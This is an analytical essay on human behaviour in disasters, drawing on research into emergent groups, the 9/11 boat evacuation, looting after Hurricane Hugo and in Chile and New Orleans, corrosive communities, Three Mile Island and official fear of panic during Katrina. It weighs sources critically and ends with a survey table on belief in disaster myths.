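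An expanding group often exists mainly on paper until volunteers join during a disaster. Officials can form an emergent group too. The group in the example consists entirely of officials, and it counts as emergent because they had not worked together as a group before and nobody had given them this job. A large organization can contain all four types at once, with some departments carrying on as usual while others improvise.

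Dynes and Aguirre were mainly interested in how such groups coordinate. An organization can coordinate by plan, with schedules and rules set in advance and penalties for departing from them, or by feedback, with people adjusting to one another as new information arrives. Feedback works better when tasks are uncertain, when people from many occupations have to cooperate and when differences in rank are small. A disaster pushes organizations toward all three conditions.

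Police and fire departments run largely by plan. This helps explain why they often refuse unfamiliar tasks, leaving that work to others, and why they have trouble using volunteers. Dynes and Aguirre also warn that people who review a disaster response may see an enormous increase in messages and conclude that coordination failed, even though coordination by feedback consists of people exchanging messages. They base their argument on organization theory and earlier fieldwork rather than new measurements, and they offer no way to tell a useful surge of calls from confusion.

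New groups tend to form when people see an urgent need that others, especially the authorities, aren't meeting. But such a need doesn't always produce a new group. *Group Emergence in Community Crises* (Parr, 1969) compared three emergencies in which new groups appeared with two in which none did, and proposed social-psychological, cultural and structural conditions to explain the difference. Five cases are too few to tell which conditions matter most.

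Researchers know even less about what goes on inside these groups. Members have to work out who is good at what, usually without having met before. *Coordinating Expertise Among Emergent Groups Responding to Disasters* applies to these groups a theory of how groups keep track of their members' knowledge, and acknowledges that much about how they work internally is still unknown.

### The boats of 11 September

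On 11 September 2001, hundreds of thousands of people had to leave Lower Manhattan. *Strength of a City*, an SSRC essay that looks at the attack through disaster research, describes how the evacuees largely started and managed the evacuation themselves. Many walked north or crossed the Brooklyn Bridge. Those who ran south reached the water and could go no further.

No single person began the boat evacuation. Ferries were already crossing the harbour that morning, and their crews took on whoever reached the piers. Tugs, tour boats and private yachts came as their captains saw the crowds along the seawall. Many boats were at work by the time the Coast Guard radioed for all available boats and began directing traffic with the harbour pilots.

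James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf of the Disaster Research Center arrived in New York two days after the September 11 attack and spent two months doing interviews. Delaware Public Media's *Disaster management* (2016) summarizes their view that people used ordinary skills in an extraordinary setting. Captains brought boats alongside, loaded them and took them across, as they did on any other day. New tasks and rules dealt with the unusual conditions. Crews painted destinations on bedsheets and hung them over the side so that passengers could find a boat to the right shore. Michael Day, a Coast Guard lieutenant who helped direct the boats, later said he had broken more rules that day than he had enforced in his career. The same vessels also carried rescue workers and supplies into the city.

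The harbour therefore had three of Dynes and Quarantelli's types of group. A ferry company carrying commuters to New Jersey was an established group doing its usual work in unusually difficult conditions, while a tug company carrying office workers was an extending group. The people who directed the boats formed an emergent group. According to the research grant's abstract, reproduced on Grantome, some of the people, companies and agencies had worked together before, but many had not.

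Nobody counted the people evacuated from Manhattan by boat on 9/11. The University of Delaware's *On 9/11, America's Dunkirk* gives a figure of half a million in nine hours, or about 55,000 an hour, while *Community Behavior and Response to Disaster* (Powers and Daily, 2010) gives a range of 300,000 to one million. The largest Staten Island ferries can take some 6,000 passengers at a time, so probably a few professional crews moved a large share of the total and the yachts moved rather few people.

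The social identity account fits the boats less well than the trains in London. Everyday norms and existing ties explain more of the boat rescue than a common fate does. The captains were not trapped with the people on the seawall, at least at first, and could have stayed on the New Jersey side. Rescuing people at the water's edge is an old norm among sailors, and many of the crews knew the harbour and one another. Lea (2013), a dissertation on the evacuation, stresses this kind of local knowledge, which researchers more often study in indigenous societies.

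### Neighbours with their hands in the rubble

An earthquake can trap people under hundreds of buildings at once, more than a city's rescue teams can search at the same time. After the earthquake in Kobe, Japan, on 17 January 1995, local people got many of those trapped out of collapsed buildings before the emergency services arrived. Estimates of the share they rescued range from 60 to 90 percent, according to Twigg and Mosel. A study of seven settlements hit by the 1980 earthquake in southern Italy found that untrained survivors from the same village had saved 90 percent of the people who came out of the ruins alive.

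Neighbours are already at the scene, and they know who lives in a house and where those people are likely to be at that hour. This matters because the chance of surviving under rubble falls steeply with time, and rescuers save most lives within the first 24 hours.

Whoever arrives first takes out the people who are easiest to reach and leaves the deeply buried for teams with lifting gear, so these percentages don't show that neighbours are better at rescue than professionals. But many of those who were easy to reach would have died waiting for the teams.

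Between 630,000 and 1.4 million volunteers came to Kobe over the following months. Many were students on a break from classes who had never volunteered before. Larger shares of the population have taken part in other disasters. An estimated 10 percent of Mexico City's residents, about two million people, did some kind of voluntary work after the 1985 earthquake. In two counties near San Francisco, 60 to 70 percent of residents joined in the response to the 1989 earthquake. Such work ranges from digging people out to making sandwiches, so these figures are better evidence of willingness to help than of how much got done.

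### Mutual aid during Covid-19

The Covid-19 pandemic was a harder test, because the danger lasted for months and came from other people, so helping a neighbour could mean infecting them. In March 2020, people across Britain set up mutual aid groups, often for a single street or ward, and used WhatsApp and Facebook to organize shopping, prescriptions and phone calls for those who had to stay at home. The think tank New Local estimated that there were more than 4,000 groups that year, with perhaps as many as three million participants. The participant figure is very rough, since members of a chat group might do anything from shopping for neighbours every day to just reading the messages.

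The National Health Service ran a central scheme at the same time. It asked for 250,000 volunteers and got about 750,000 within days, but many waited weeks for something to do. A street group could pass on a request for milk in a minute. This resembles the contrast Dynes and Aguirre drew between feedback and plans, although the central scheme had to check who its volunteers were, and most street groups did not.

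Early mapping showed that the mutual aid groups were more common in better-off districts, where more people could work from home and had time to spare. Many groups wound down when the first lockdown eased.

### Where self-organization falls short

Volunteers can get in the way of relief work. Between 30,000 and 40,000 unaffiliated volunteers turned up at the World Trade Center site, and the American Red Cross received 22,000 offers of help in two and a half weeks. After the Wenchuan earthquake of 2008, a Chinese official complained that anybody with a van was driving supplies to the disaster zone, so troops who should have been doing relief work ended up taking care of volunteers. Disaster researchers call this movement of people and goods convergence. Volunteers often arrive without food, shelter or protective clothing and use up what the survivors need. On the Russian island of Sakhalin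 in 1995, untrained rescuers made it harder to get people out of collapsed buildings.

Groups that don't know about one another also do the same job twice. Kobe's volunteers had this problem until some of them set up an umbrella organization, the Nishinomiya Volunteer Network. It coordinated the new groups, worked with the government to distribute food and asked the shelters what people needed. Emergent groups can evidently correct such faults themselves, but they become more like ordinary organizations when they do.

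Exclusion is more serious, because it comes from the same loyalty that makes people help. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, groups with good connections to aid agencies got shelter, while poorer people without such connections did not. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, strong local networks sped up recovery from the 2004 tsunami for some but raised barriers for women, migrants, Muslims and Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste system. Residents of Concepción, in Chile, barricaded their streets in 2010 because they feared looters, and to them this probably felt a lot like solidarity. The social identity account is consistent with all these cases, since people who help "us" have to decide who belongs to the group, but it doesn't predict very well whom they will include.

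Most emergent groups are short-lived. Some exist for only a few hours, and members come and go, taking what they have learned with them. Many have no leader for outside agencies to contact. A few last, such as Japan's national volunteer network, which grew out of the response to the Kobe earthquake and was active again after the 2011 tsunami. More often, people go back to work, or cooperation gives way to quarrels over blame and compensation.

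All these groups relied on equipment and services that still worked. The boats had fuel and radios, and they took people to a shore with electricity, trains and hospitals. Britain's mutual aid groups needed mobile phones, online payments and stocked supermarkets. Twigg and Mosel found very little research on long crises, or on places with violent conflict or failing governments, though wartime volunteers provide some evidence.

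People may also trust their tools too much. In experiments that Kordoni and colleagues summarize, people followed a rescue robot towards an exit even after watching it make a mistake. They were less likely to follow it when others were heading a different way. A crowd can therefore draw people away from a faulty robot, but only if enough of them have a reason to go elsewhere.

### A paradise built in hell?

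The essayist Rebecca Solnit draws the broadest conclusions from this research in *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009), which covers disasters from the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 to Hurricane Katrina. She argues that people in disasters often find a purpose and closeness that ordinary life denies them, and that this shows what kind of society they are capable of at other times.

In *The Real 9/11*, a revised essay that draws on the book, Solnit (2026) applies the argument to New York. She argues that citizens succeeded that day while institutions failed. New Yorkers rescued one another, but politicians and the media, she says, then replaced that history with a story about terror and men in uniform, which made it easier to start a war. Governments like to believe that people panic, she writes, because the belief justifies controlling them. She adds that the cliché has become less common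 in entertainment and news since she first wrote about it. When she says that few people panicked "other than the President", she is using "panicked" loosely, as an insult.

Some psychologists are sympathetic to the political argument. Drury and Cocking, in *7/7 and the promise of community resilience*, write that the shared identity behind mutual support is also the basis of collective empowerment, and use Solnit's cases to show how authorities have treated such communities as a threat. Naomi Klein's *The Shock Doctrine* (2007) gives a much bleaker account, in which disasters leave people too disoriented to resist what the powerful do next. Both accounts can be true of the same city, because residents who run a kitchen well in the first week may still lose the dispute over rebuilding a year later.

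Solnit's evidence that people behave well in disasters is solid and agrees with most of the fieldwork, though critics often say she romanticizes disaster. Her contrast between citizens and institutions is weaker, even in her own examples. She praises the safe evacuation of two schools near the World Trade Center, but those were public schools, and the teachers who led the children out were doing their jobs. The boat evacuation depended on ferry companies, licensed pilots and the Coast Guard. Institutions that let their staff improvise did well on September 11, which is closer to what Dynes and Aguirre would have predicted than to Solnit's contrast.

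It is also hard to infer from a disaster how people would live together in normal times. For a few days, nearly everyone agrees on what matters most, and people rarely ask who will pay for the food. Ordinary politics is mostly about people who want different things, and those differences remain after the disaster.

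## When cooperation breaks down

After Hurricane Hugo hit St. Croix in September 1989, residents looted on a scale that disaster researchers knew only from riots. Quarantelli had argued for decades that looting is rare in disasters, but he accepted that it had happened on St. Croix. Cooperation has also weakened when people could not see the danger, disagreed about whether it existed, or had someone to blame, and when an emergency lasted for months.

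### Looting on St. Croix

Looting is rare in most disasters. Quarantelli (1994) wrote in *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters* that often not a single case occurs, although surveys typically find that 70 to 90 percent of residents have heard stories about it. The few thefts mostly involve things of little value, which sightseers often take as souvenirs. Members of security forces sent from elsewhere to prevent looting occasionally steal too.

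The Disaster Research Center surveyed the businesses in St. Croix's major shopping centres after Hurricane Hugo, so the evidence of looting there doesn't depend on rumour. Gangs took consumer goods first, then other people emptied hardware and furniture shops, and eventually people with regular jobs joined in to get food. Looters mostly left homes, schools and hospitals alone. The island had large gaps between rich and poor, high everyday crime and ineffective local police, and the hurricane had wrecked nearly all its housing. *Pentagon Reports Looting in Hugo's Wake*, a news report from that week, describes hundreds of heavily armed military police and FBI agents arriving to help stop the looting.

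Quarantelli replied by narrowing the claim. In *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities* (2008), he argued that looting is still very rare in typical disasters in Western societies, that the picture elsewhere is unclear, and that mass looting can occur in a catastrophe if certain social conditions are present. The narrower claim is reasonable but harder to test. Anyone can call a city atypical after looting has occurred, so the conditions are useful only if researchers can check them before a disaster.

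The same islands had something close to such a test in September 2017, when two Category 5 hurricanes, Irma and Maria, struck within two weeks of each other. Federal help was slow again, and electricity took two to three months to return. Louis-Charles, Aguirre and Kitnurse interviewed 68 people across the US Virgin Islands, including householders, business owners and police officers. A third of the households believed there had been looting, mainly because it had happened after earlier hurricanes, but none knew of a neighbour who had lost anything to thieves. Many described neighbours helping. Business owners credited a strict curfew and the early arrival of the National Guard with limiting looting.

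The police officers in that study said they knew of no looted businesses, but St. Thomas Source's *Looting happened on St Croix police and guard out in force* (2017) reported that multiple witnesses had seen the results of looting in three parts of St. Croix, and the police commissioner acknowledged some minor cases at the time. The interviews with business owners that Louis-Charles and colleagues describe took place on the other two main islands. Looting in 2017 was therefore probably much less common than in 1989, but more common than the interviews suggest.

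### Taking food and taking televisions

Burglary in the Virgin Islands rose sharply in the four months after the 2017 storms and then fell. Louis-Charles and colleagues think people were taking what they needed to survive until aid arrived. The timing fits that explanation, but burglary would also have fallen as the lights came back on and the police recovered. Some of the burgled shops on St. Croix sold scuba gear and souvenirs, which people didn't need to survive.

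Someone who takes water from a closed shop to give to a neighbour is breaking the law and cooperating at the same time. In Live Science's *Post-Disaster Looting*, the researcher Kruger doubts whether taking supplies to stay alive should count as stealing. Researchers seldom know what people took or why, so they infer it from where the thefts happened.

The best attempt to study looting comes from Chile, where a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck on 27 February 2010. For *Consumption insurance vs. criminal know how*, Sepúlveda and Ormeño (2011) asked mayors' offices whether people had looted supermarkets in the following week. They had in about 18 of the 197 municipalities sampled (9 percent). Groups of more than 40 people typically broke in openly, in daylight. Looting was more common where poverty was high, the damage was severe and bank branches had closed. Once the economists accounted for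 these conditions, it had no connection with past crime rates. Burglaries of shops and other non-residential buildings in general, by contrast, followed past crime rates but not poverty or damage.

Sepúlveda and Ormeño conclude that otherwise law-abiding people raided supermarkets after the earthquake in Chile because they could not get food any other way. The earthquake struck just before payday, when many households had little cash, and newspapers reported that some shops had raised the price of staples by up to 200 percent. Relatives and neighbours usually help in such a crisis, but they have little to lend when the same shock has hit them too. Han writes in *Earthquake in Chile* that people broke into the supermarkets after 48 hours of a confused state response.

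Yet when police in Concepción announced house-to-house searches and a brief amnesty, residents left new televisions and fridges by the roadside. One of them told Reuters, in Stabroek News' *Chile looters give up quake spoils to avoid arrest* (2010), that everyone had followed one person who went out to steal, and that "this was not done out of necessity". Large supermarkets also sell televisions, so people who looted one weren't necessarily hungry. Data on whole municipalities also can't show whether the looters were poor. Need probably explains where the looting started better than it explains everything people took.

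The looting didn't do lasting damage to relations between neighbours. García Hombrados (2019), in *The lasting effects of natural disasters on property crime*, used a yearly survey of more than 25,000 urban households, which also captures unreported crimes. Home burglary was 15 to 30 percent lower that year in the hardest-hit areas than in areas the earthquake had not directly affected, and it stayed lower for the four years he studied. He also found stronger community life in the hardest-hit areas and more neighbours acting together to prevent crime. These findings don't contradict the accounts from Concepción, because a yearly survey could easily miss a week of high crime.

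### Burglary in New Orleans

Criminologists have challenged the general finding more directly. Frailing and Harper (2010), in *School Kids and Oil Rigs*, used burglary as a stand-in for looting and compared three hurricanes that hit New Orleans, in 1947, 1965 and 2005 (Katrina). Burglary rates were significantly higher in both the month before and the month after Katrina than around the other two storms. Pinkerton's *Hurricanes and crime*, a security company's summary of such research, reports that burglary nearly tripled from the month before Katrina to the month after. Frailing and Harper attribute the higher rates to decades of economic decline, in which well-paid manufacturing jobs gave way to low-paid work in hotels and restaurants.

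Burglary is a rough measure of looting, especially in a flooded city. Breaking into a pharmacy for insulin counts the same as breaking in for narcotics. Most residents had left, so a rate per resident depends heavily on how many remained. Van Brown (2026), in *Forecasting Crime During Disaster*, also reports that officers filed nearly half of the looting complaints under a special code for lost or stolen property because they could not tell theft from storm losses.

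Other evidence about Katrina is no firmer. Harper and Frailing (2012), in *Crime and Criminal Justice in Disaster*, repeat a police statement that looters hit all but one of the city's drugstores and targeted the narcotics safes rather than water or diapers. *Disaster mythology*, a study of the press coverage, found that the looting reports were mainly repeated second-hand accounts. Looting did take place in New Orleans, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of it was for food.

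Elsewhere the results are mixed. *Examining Postdisaster Behavior Through a Criminological Lens* reports short-term increases in burglary after some disasters, and *Do earthquakes increase or decrease crime?* finds that the Mexican earthquakes of September 2017 increased assault by 14 percent and vandalism by 8 percent. A 2025 national study of the United States, summarized in A&E's *Does Crime Really Increase After a Natural Disaster?* (2026), found less crime after winter storms and more after severe thunderstorms. García Hombrados notes that only two of the earlier studies he reviewed had compared affected places with unaffected ones. One found that most kinds of crime rose after disasters in India, and the other found that property and violent crime fell after disasters in Florida while domestic violence rose.

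Domestic violence is a more serious exception than looting because it can rise where and when most people are helping each other. After the 1989 earthquake near San Francisco, most residents of Santa Cruz County joined in the response, yet requests for restraining orders in Santa Cruz rose by 50 percent, according to Van Brown. Researchers who watched the streets would have missed this violence.

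Much of this dispute arises because sociologists ask what most people do, while criminologists ask whether crime goes up. Even if burglary triples, burglars are still a small minority, and their neighbours may be sharing food. The older research went too far only when writers took the finding that most people help to mean that crime doesn't happen.

### When people disagree about the harm

People can see what a tornado has destroyed, but they can't see how far buried chemicals have spread, whether the chemicals have made a particular child ill, or when the danger is over. In 1991, the sociologists William Freudenburg and Timothy Jones introduced the term "corrosive community" for a community divided by blame, distrust and litigation after the second kind of disaster.

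Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, shows how the division starts. The Hooker Chemical Company had buried about 20,000 tons of waste there before selling the land to the school board in 1953. In August 1978 the state advised pregnant women and children under two who lived closest to the dump to leave, and soon offered to buy the nearest homes. Families a few streets further out had to stay. They could not tell whether the state had set the boundary based on where the chemicals were or on how many homes it could afford to buy.

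Martha Fowlkes and Patricia Miller interviewed residents and found that people with young children tended to believe the contamination had spread widely, while older people, whose house was often their main asset, tended to think it had not. Both groups had reasons for their view, and neither could prove the other wrong. Playing down real contamination would put children at risk, while raising a false alarm would make everyone's house worthless for nothing. Tenants in the nearby public housing, most of them Black, felt that the homeowners' campaign ignored them.

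Love Canal also produced a very effective emergent group. Lois Gibbs, who had never led a campaign before, organized the homeowners, and in May 1980 some of them held two federal officials for several hours. Days later President Carter declared an emergency that allowed hundreds more families to move. People who agreed about the danger cooperated closely, so "corrosive" fits the neighbourhood as a whole better than the groups within it.

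Sociologists measured the effects more systematically after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska, on 24 March 1989. The oil never reached the town of Cordova, but most people there depended on fishing in the sound. Steven Picou and colleagues surveyed Cordova and Petersburg, a similar fishing town far from the spill, using a standard questionnaire about intrusive thoughts and avoiding reminders. Stress was much higher in Cordova, and it still was in later surveys. Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues interviewed 599 people in 13 Alaskan communities about a year after the spill. The most exposed were 3.6 times as likely as the unexposed to have generalized anxiety disorder and 2.9 times as likely to have post-traumatic stress disorder. People with more exposure also reported that their relations with relatives, friends and neighbours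 had declined more.

Money caused some of these quarrels. Exxon hired local boats and workers for the clean-up at high rates, and people who refused to work for the company resented neighbours who got rich from it. The lawsuits went on for nearly twenty years. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, and the Supreme Court reduced the sum to about $500 million in 2008. Three and a half years after the spill, Picou and colleagues found that being a litigant and finding the litigation stressful were among the best predictors of distress. But the people who sued were often those who had lost most, so the survey can't show how much of the distress the lawsuits caused.

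Later studies only partly confirm the contrast between natural and technological disasters. Andrew Baum and colleagues found that, months later, people living near a leaking toxic dump had more symptoms of stress than people who had been through a flood. But in a 2002 review of studies of 160 groups of disaster victims, the clearest difference Fran Norris and colleagues found between types of disaster was that mass violence did more psychological harm than natural or technological disasters. In *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* (2004), Auf der Heide names only chronic disasters involving hazardous substances as a "possible exception" to the rule that disasters unite people.

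The label "technological" therefore probably matters less than three features that often go with it: harm that people can dispute, a company or agency they can blame, and a long fight over compensation. The *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010 had all three, and surveys on the Alabama coast afterward found distress similar to Cordova's. A train crash also results from the failure of something people built, but the damage is plain and the danger is soon over.

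### Flight from a danger nobody can see

People usually doubt a warning and look for confirmation before they move, but after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, far more people left than were advised to. The reactor began to overheat on 28 March 1979. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, a group of about 3,400 people. About 144,000 people left, roughly 39 percent of those living within 15 miles and more than forty times the number he had advised to go.

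In the telephone survey behind this estimate, most of those who left said the situation seemed dangerous and the information was confusing. The company had played the accident down, while federal officials worried publicly that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. Auf der Heide writes that in accidents with unfamiliar or invisible threats, people sometimes read vague or inconsistent warnings as if the worst were likely. A family with a car and relatives a hundred miles away could avoid the risk of a far greater loss by giving up a few days to leave.

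Families left together over several days, and most went to stay with friends or relatives, so the evacuation wasn't panic in the strict sense. The plant had released very little radiation, but nobody in Harrisburg could have known that on the Friday. The governor had also implied that the air was dangerous for small children, and parents don't usually send children that young away alone.

Doctors in the Indian city of Surat reported pneumonic plague in September 1994, and within days between 300,000 and 600,000 people had left, out of a population of under two million. The disease killed about 50 people. Many of those who fled were migrant workers from the textile mills and diamond workshops who had families elsewhere to go back to. Untreated pneumonic plague is nearly always fatal and spreads through the air, so they had good reason to leave, even though any of them might have carried the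 disease to another town.

Many of Surat's private doctors fled as well. A doctor who leaves patients behind out of fear during an epidemic is abandoning the kind of obligation that the strict definition of panic refers to. The doctors who left are therefore better evidence of panic than the crowds at the railway station, which news reports showed far more often. But the public hospital kept working, and antibiotics soon brought the outbreak under control. Nobody surveyed a representative sample of the people who fled, so we don't know how many left relatives or patients behind.

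People don't always flee an invisible danger. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed more than half a million Americans, by a conservative estimate that Auf der Heide cites. People didn't flee en masse, and volunteers took food to the sick knowing they could catch the disease. In the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground, passengers walked out only a little faster than usual after an announcement about poison gas. Influenza was everywhere in 1918, so people had nowhere safer to go, whereas they could get away from Three Mile Island and Surat.

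### How long solidarity lasts

To measure solidarity after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the sociologist Randall Collins counted the American flags on houses and cars. People took one or two weeks to settle on the flag as a symbol. Displays stayed high for two to three months and declined towards normal within six to nine months. Flags indicate mood, however, and are an imperfect measure of cooperation, because someone can take one down and still help a neighbour.

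After the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, James Pennebaker and Kent Harber repeatedly phoned residents to ask how often they talked and thought about it. People talked about it constantly for two or three weeks. Then they grew tired of hearing about it, though they were still thinking about it themselves, and T-shirts appeared that thanked others for not sharing their earthquake experience. Fran Norris and Krzysztof Kaniasty similarly found that survivors of floods and hurricanes received a lot of help at first, but many later felt they had less support than before the disaster, because the people they relied on were also worn out or had moved away.

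García Hombrados's finding that burglary in Chile stayed lower for four years need not contradict these findings, because he measured something different. Practical arrangements, such as a joint alarm or an agreement to watch one another's houses, probably last longer than the feeling that led neighbours to make them.

### Covid-19 stockpiling and compliance

Covid-19 tested how people behave under scarcity and in a long emergency. In March 2020, British shops ran out of toilet paper, pasta and flour. Martin O'Connell, Áureo de Paula and Kate Smith studied records of what thousands of households bought and found that purchases surged mainly because more households than usual bought these goods. Newspapers blamed "panic buying", but the average amount each household bought per trip rose only slightly, and few people filled a trolley with toilet paper.

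If one household in ten normally buys pasta in a given week and two in ten do so before a lockdown, sales double even though nobody buys more than one packet. Supermarkets keep little spare stock, so the shelves empty, and other shoppers then have a good reason to buy whenever they see any, like the depositors in the Cincinnati bank run. This is a failure of cooperation rather than panic. Wealthier households increased their buying most, leaving less for people who could afford only a week's food at a time.

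Many people expected the public to tire of Covid restrictions. Anna Petherick and colleagues analysed surveys from 14 countries between March and December 2020 and found that reported physical distancing declined gradually while mask-wearing increased. Wearing a mask takes little effort and becomes a habit, whereas keeping away from friends gets harder. In Britain, under half of the people who had symptoms said they had fully isolated themselves. Those with young children or money problems were less likely to do so. They were often as willing as others but could not afford to stay at home. People tend to exaggerate their good behaviour in surveys, so the true figures are probably lower.

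Political disagreement also reduced compliance early in the pandemic. Phone-location data from March to May 2020 show that Americans in counties that had voted for Donald Trump in 2016 cut back on travel and outings less than those in counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton. Fatigue can't explain this, because it happened at the height of the first wave, when mutual aid groups were still spreading in Britain. Americans disagreed about how dangerous the virus was, much as Love Canal residents had disagreed about the chemicals.

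### Which conditions occur together

None of these conditions reliably causes a breakdown on its own. In most poor places, people don't loot after a disaster, and people looted supermarkets in only one in ten of the Chilean municipalities. New York had blackouts in 1965, 1977 and 2003, but people looted and burned shops on a large scale only in 1977, when police arrested more than 3,700 people. Van Brown points to what New Yorkers had been through by then, including rising poverty, the city's near-bankruptcy and police corruption. Inequality and police corruption had also marked New Orleans before Katrina.

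A weakness of this comparison is that Van Brown chose two cities where crime had occurred. Van Brown acknowledges that New York also had many poor people in 1965 and 2003. A better test would start with cities that share these conditions and count how many stayed calm. On present evidence, the worst looting has followed a sudden loss of services or supplies in places where many people already felt cheated and the police were weak or distrusted. Outside help also came late on St. Croix and in New Orleans.

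Corrosive communities, by contrast, form when people can't agree on the harm, someone else may have to pay for it, and the dispute drags on. Looting usually breaks out within days and stops when soldiers or supplies arrive, while a corrosive community can take years to form and may never fully recover. New Orleans went through both. Its residents waited days for help in 2005, then spent years in court over who was to blame for the failed levees.

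## What officials and AI companies expect of the public

Some people in New Orleans waited longer for help in 2005 because officials believed false reports of mass murder. Officials who expect people to panic or riot tend to tell them less, send guards before supplies and keep volunteers out. Leaders of AI companies seem instead to expect a political backlash after a major AI incident. Most published emergency plans for AI include nothing for the public to do.

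### How a belief in panic changes a response

*Images of Disaster Behavior* (Quarantelli and Dynes, 1971) describes how an official would act if he believed the popular picture of disasters. If he thought people panic when they hear of danger, he would delay a warning until the disaster threatened at least as much damage as the panic. If he thought survivors were too dazed to look after themselves, he would want outside agencies to send supplies without first finding out what was needed. If he expected crime to surge, he would call for soldiers and perhaps martial law. A well-meaning official could therefore do harm by acting reasonably on these beliefs.

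Evidence on warnings suggested that people fail to leave much more often than they stampede. Before Hurricane Carla in 1961, more than half the people on the threatened coast of Texas and Louisiana had over four days' notice. More than half a million left, but 35 percent stayed at home and another 22 percent only moved elsewhere in their own community. An official who delays a warning to prevent a stampede therefore makes the more common problem worse.

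Officials still withhold information because they fear that the public will panic. *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* (Drury, Novelli and Stott, 2013) reports that this fear led the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to restrict what it told people about preparing for chemical and biological attacks. Building managers and event stewards use code phrases such as "Inspector Sands" so that the public won't know there is a fire. A code is useful while staff check an alarm that is probably false, but it delays people's escape if the fire is real. In March 2020, President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he liked playing down the coronavirus "because I don't want to create a panic". Such statements don't prove that the speaker expects panic, because fear of panic is also a convenient excuse for politicians who have bad news.

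Fear of disorder can also delay aid. A few days after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Belgian medical team left its field hospital for the night because it could not get guards. A CNN reporter who was also a neurosurgeon stayed with the patients.

Turning away volunteers and supplies is harder to judge. After Katrina, the president of a parish neighbouring New Orleans said that FEMA had turned back three trucks of drinking water from Walmart. But convergence, the rush of people and supplies to a disaster site, is a real problem, and an official who stops untrained people from climbing on rubble may be right.

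Drury and his co-authors suggest that when officials withhold information or shut people out of the response, they can cause the behavior they feared. People who find out that officials kept something from them trust the next message less, and people shut out of the response have less chance to organize. The evidence is better for a similar effect in the policing of protests, where police who treat a peaceful crowd as a mob can make it angry.

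### Elite panic

Lee Clarke and the risk-communication researcher Caron Chess named this pattern in *Elites and Panic* (2008). They pointed out that people almost always accuse the public, rather than the people in charge, of panicking. They claimed that elites fear panic, cause it, and panic themselves.

Before 2000, many people expected old software to fail at the turn of the year because it stored years as two digits. American officials worried about both the computers and the public's reaction. The Federal Reserve arranged for about $50 billion in extra banknotes in case people rushed to withdraw cash. They didn't, though the preparations may have helped reassure them.

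Officials can cause a deadly crush, as the police did by firing tear gas into the football crowd in Ghana, but more often they cause alarm. In February 2003 the US government advised households to keep duct tape and plastic sheeting in case of a chemical attack. Some hardware shops sold out of both, though buying supplies on official advice isn't panic in the strict sense.

The claim that elites themselves panic also uses a looser sense of the word, roughly an overreaction by someone with power. Clarke and Chess drew partly on their research into the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. After an aide opened one of the letters in a Senate office on 15 October, officials quickly gave staff antibiotics and closed the building. The sorting centre that had handled the letter stayed open for six more days, and two of its workers died. Health officials had thought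 a sealed envelope could not leak, so keeping the centre open was a mistake as well as unequal treatment, but nobody had fled or abandoned anyone out of acute fear.

"Elite panic" is still a useful term because an official's mistaken fear can affect far more people than a bystander's. But the term can also blame officials without explaining what they did, a problem Clarke saw in the word "panic". Officials are usually short of information, and voters punish them more for failing to prevent a riot than for posting guards who turn out to be unnecessary.

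### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina reached New Orleans on Monday 29 August 2005. On Wednesday evening, with people still on rooftops, Mayor Ray Nagin ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and go after looters. On Thursday Governor Kathleen Blanco announced the arrival of National Guard troops just back from Iraq and said that they "know how to shoot and kill". Over the next few days, the mayor and the police chief described murders and the rape of small children in the Superdome, the stadium where many residents had taken shelter.

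Reporters from the local *Times-Picayune* checked these stories later that month. Workers had gone to the Superdome prepared to collect as many as 200 bodies and found six. Four people had died of natural causes, one of an overdose and one in an apparent suicide. Another four bodies were in the convention centre, where one person appeared to have been killed.

*Metaphors Matter* (2006), by Kathleen Tierney, Christine Bevc and Erica Kuligowski, examines newspaper coverage of Hurricane Katrina. Journalists first described New Orleans as if there were a riot, then as a war zone. The paper argues that these images, which drew on familiar disaster myths, justified treating the city as a place to retake when its residents needed water and transport. Most of the people still there were Black, and many were poor, which made the stories easier for some audiences to believe.

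In 2006 a US House committee concluded that exaggerated reports of violence had delayed relief by frightening off truck and bus drivers and diverting resources to security. Police from the suburb of Gretna blocked a bridge that people were trying to cross to leave flooded New Orleans on foot. On 4 September 2005, officers responding to a report of gunfire shot six unarmed people on and near the Danziger Bridge, killing two.

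Newspaper coverage can't show what officials would have done without the rumours. Officials had some grounds for concern, since people did loot and recorded burglary rose sharply. Other rescuers kept working when the city's police left rescue work, and the Coast Guard alone rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people. Many of the worst delays, such as the wait for buses, had other causes. The false reports slowed an already slow response, but nobody has measured by how much.

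About 250 police officers, roughly 15 percent of the force, left their posts without permission. Many had lost their homes or were looking for their families. Their departures count against disaster researchers' long-held view that emergency workers rarely abandon their jobs. They are also at least as close to panic in the strict sense as anything reliably reported from the Superdome.

### Who believes disaster myths?

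Most research on belief in disaster myths concerns journalists and the public, although a police commander's beliefs matter more in an emergency. Drury and colleagues surveyed 448 people in Britain: 115 police officers, 46 civilian safety professionals such as emergency planners, 120 football stewards, 89 members of the public and 78 students. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so an average above 4 means a group leaned towards agreement.

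| View | Police | Safety professionals | Stewards | Public | Students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowds panic in emergencies | 4.07 | 3.86 | 5.77 | 5.30 | 5.42 |
| People in crowds act selfishly | 3.51 | 3.66 | 4.01 | 4.39 | 3.48 |
| Social order breaks down | 4.17 | 4.36 | 4.79 | 4.95 | 4.45 |
| Survivors wait helplessly for rescue | 2.92 | 3.33 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| Survivors help one another | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.67 | 4.91 | 5.00 |
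| Authorities need to use coercion | 3.95 | 4.02 | 5.63 | 4.89 | 4.26 |
| Authorities should restrict information | 2.76 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 3.47 | 3.38 |

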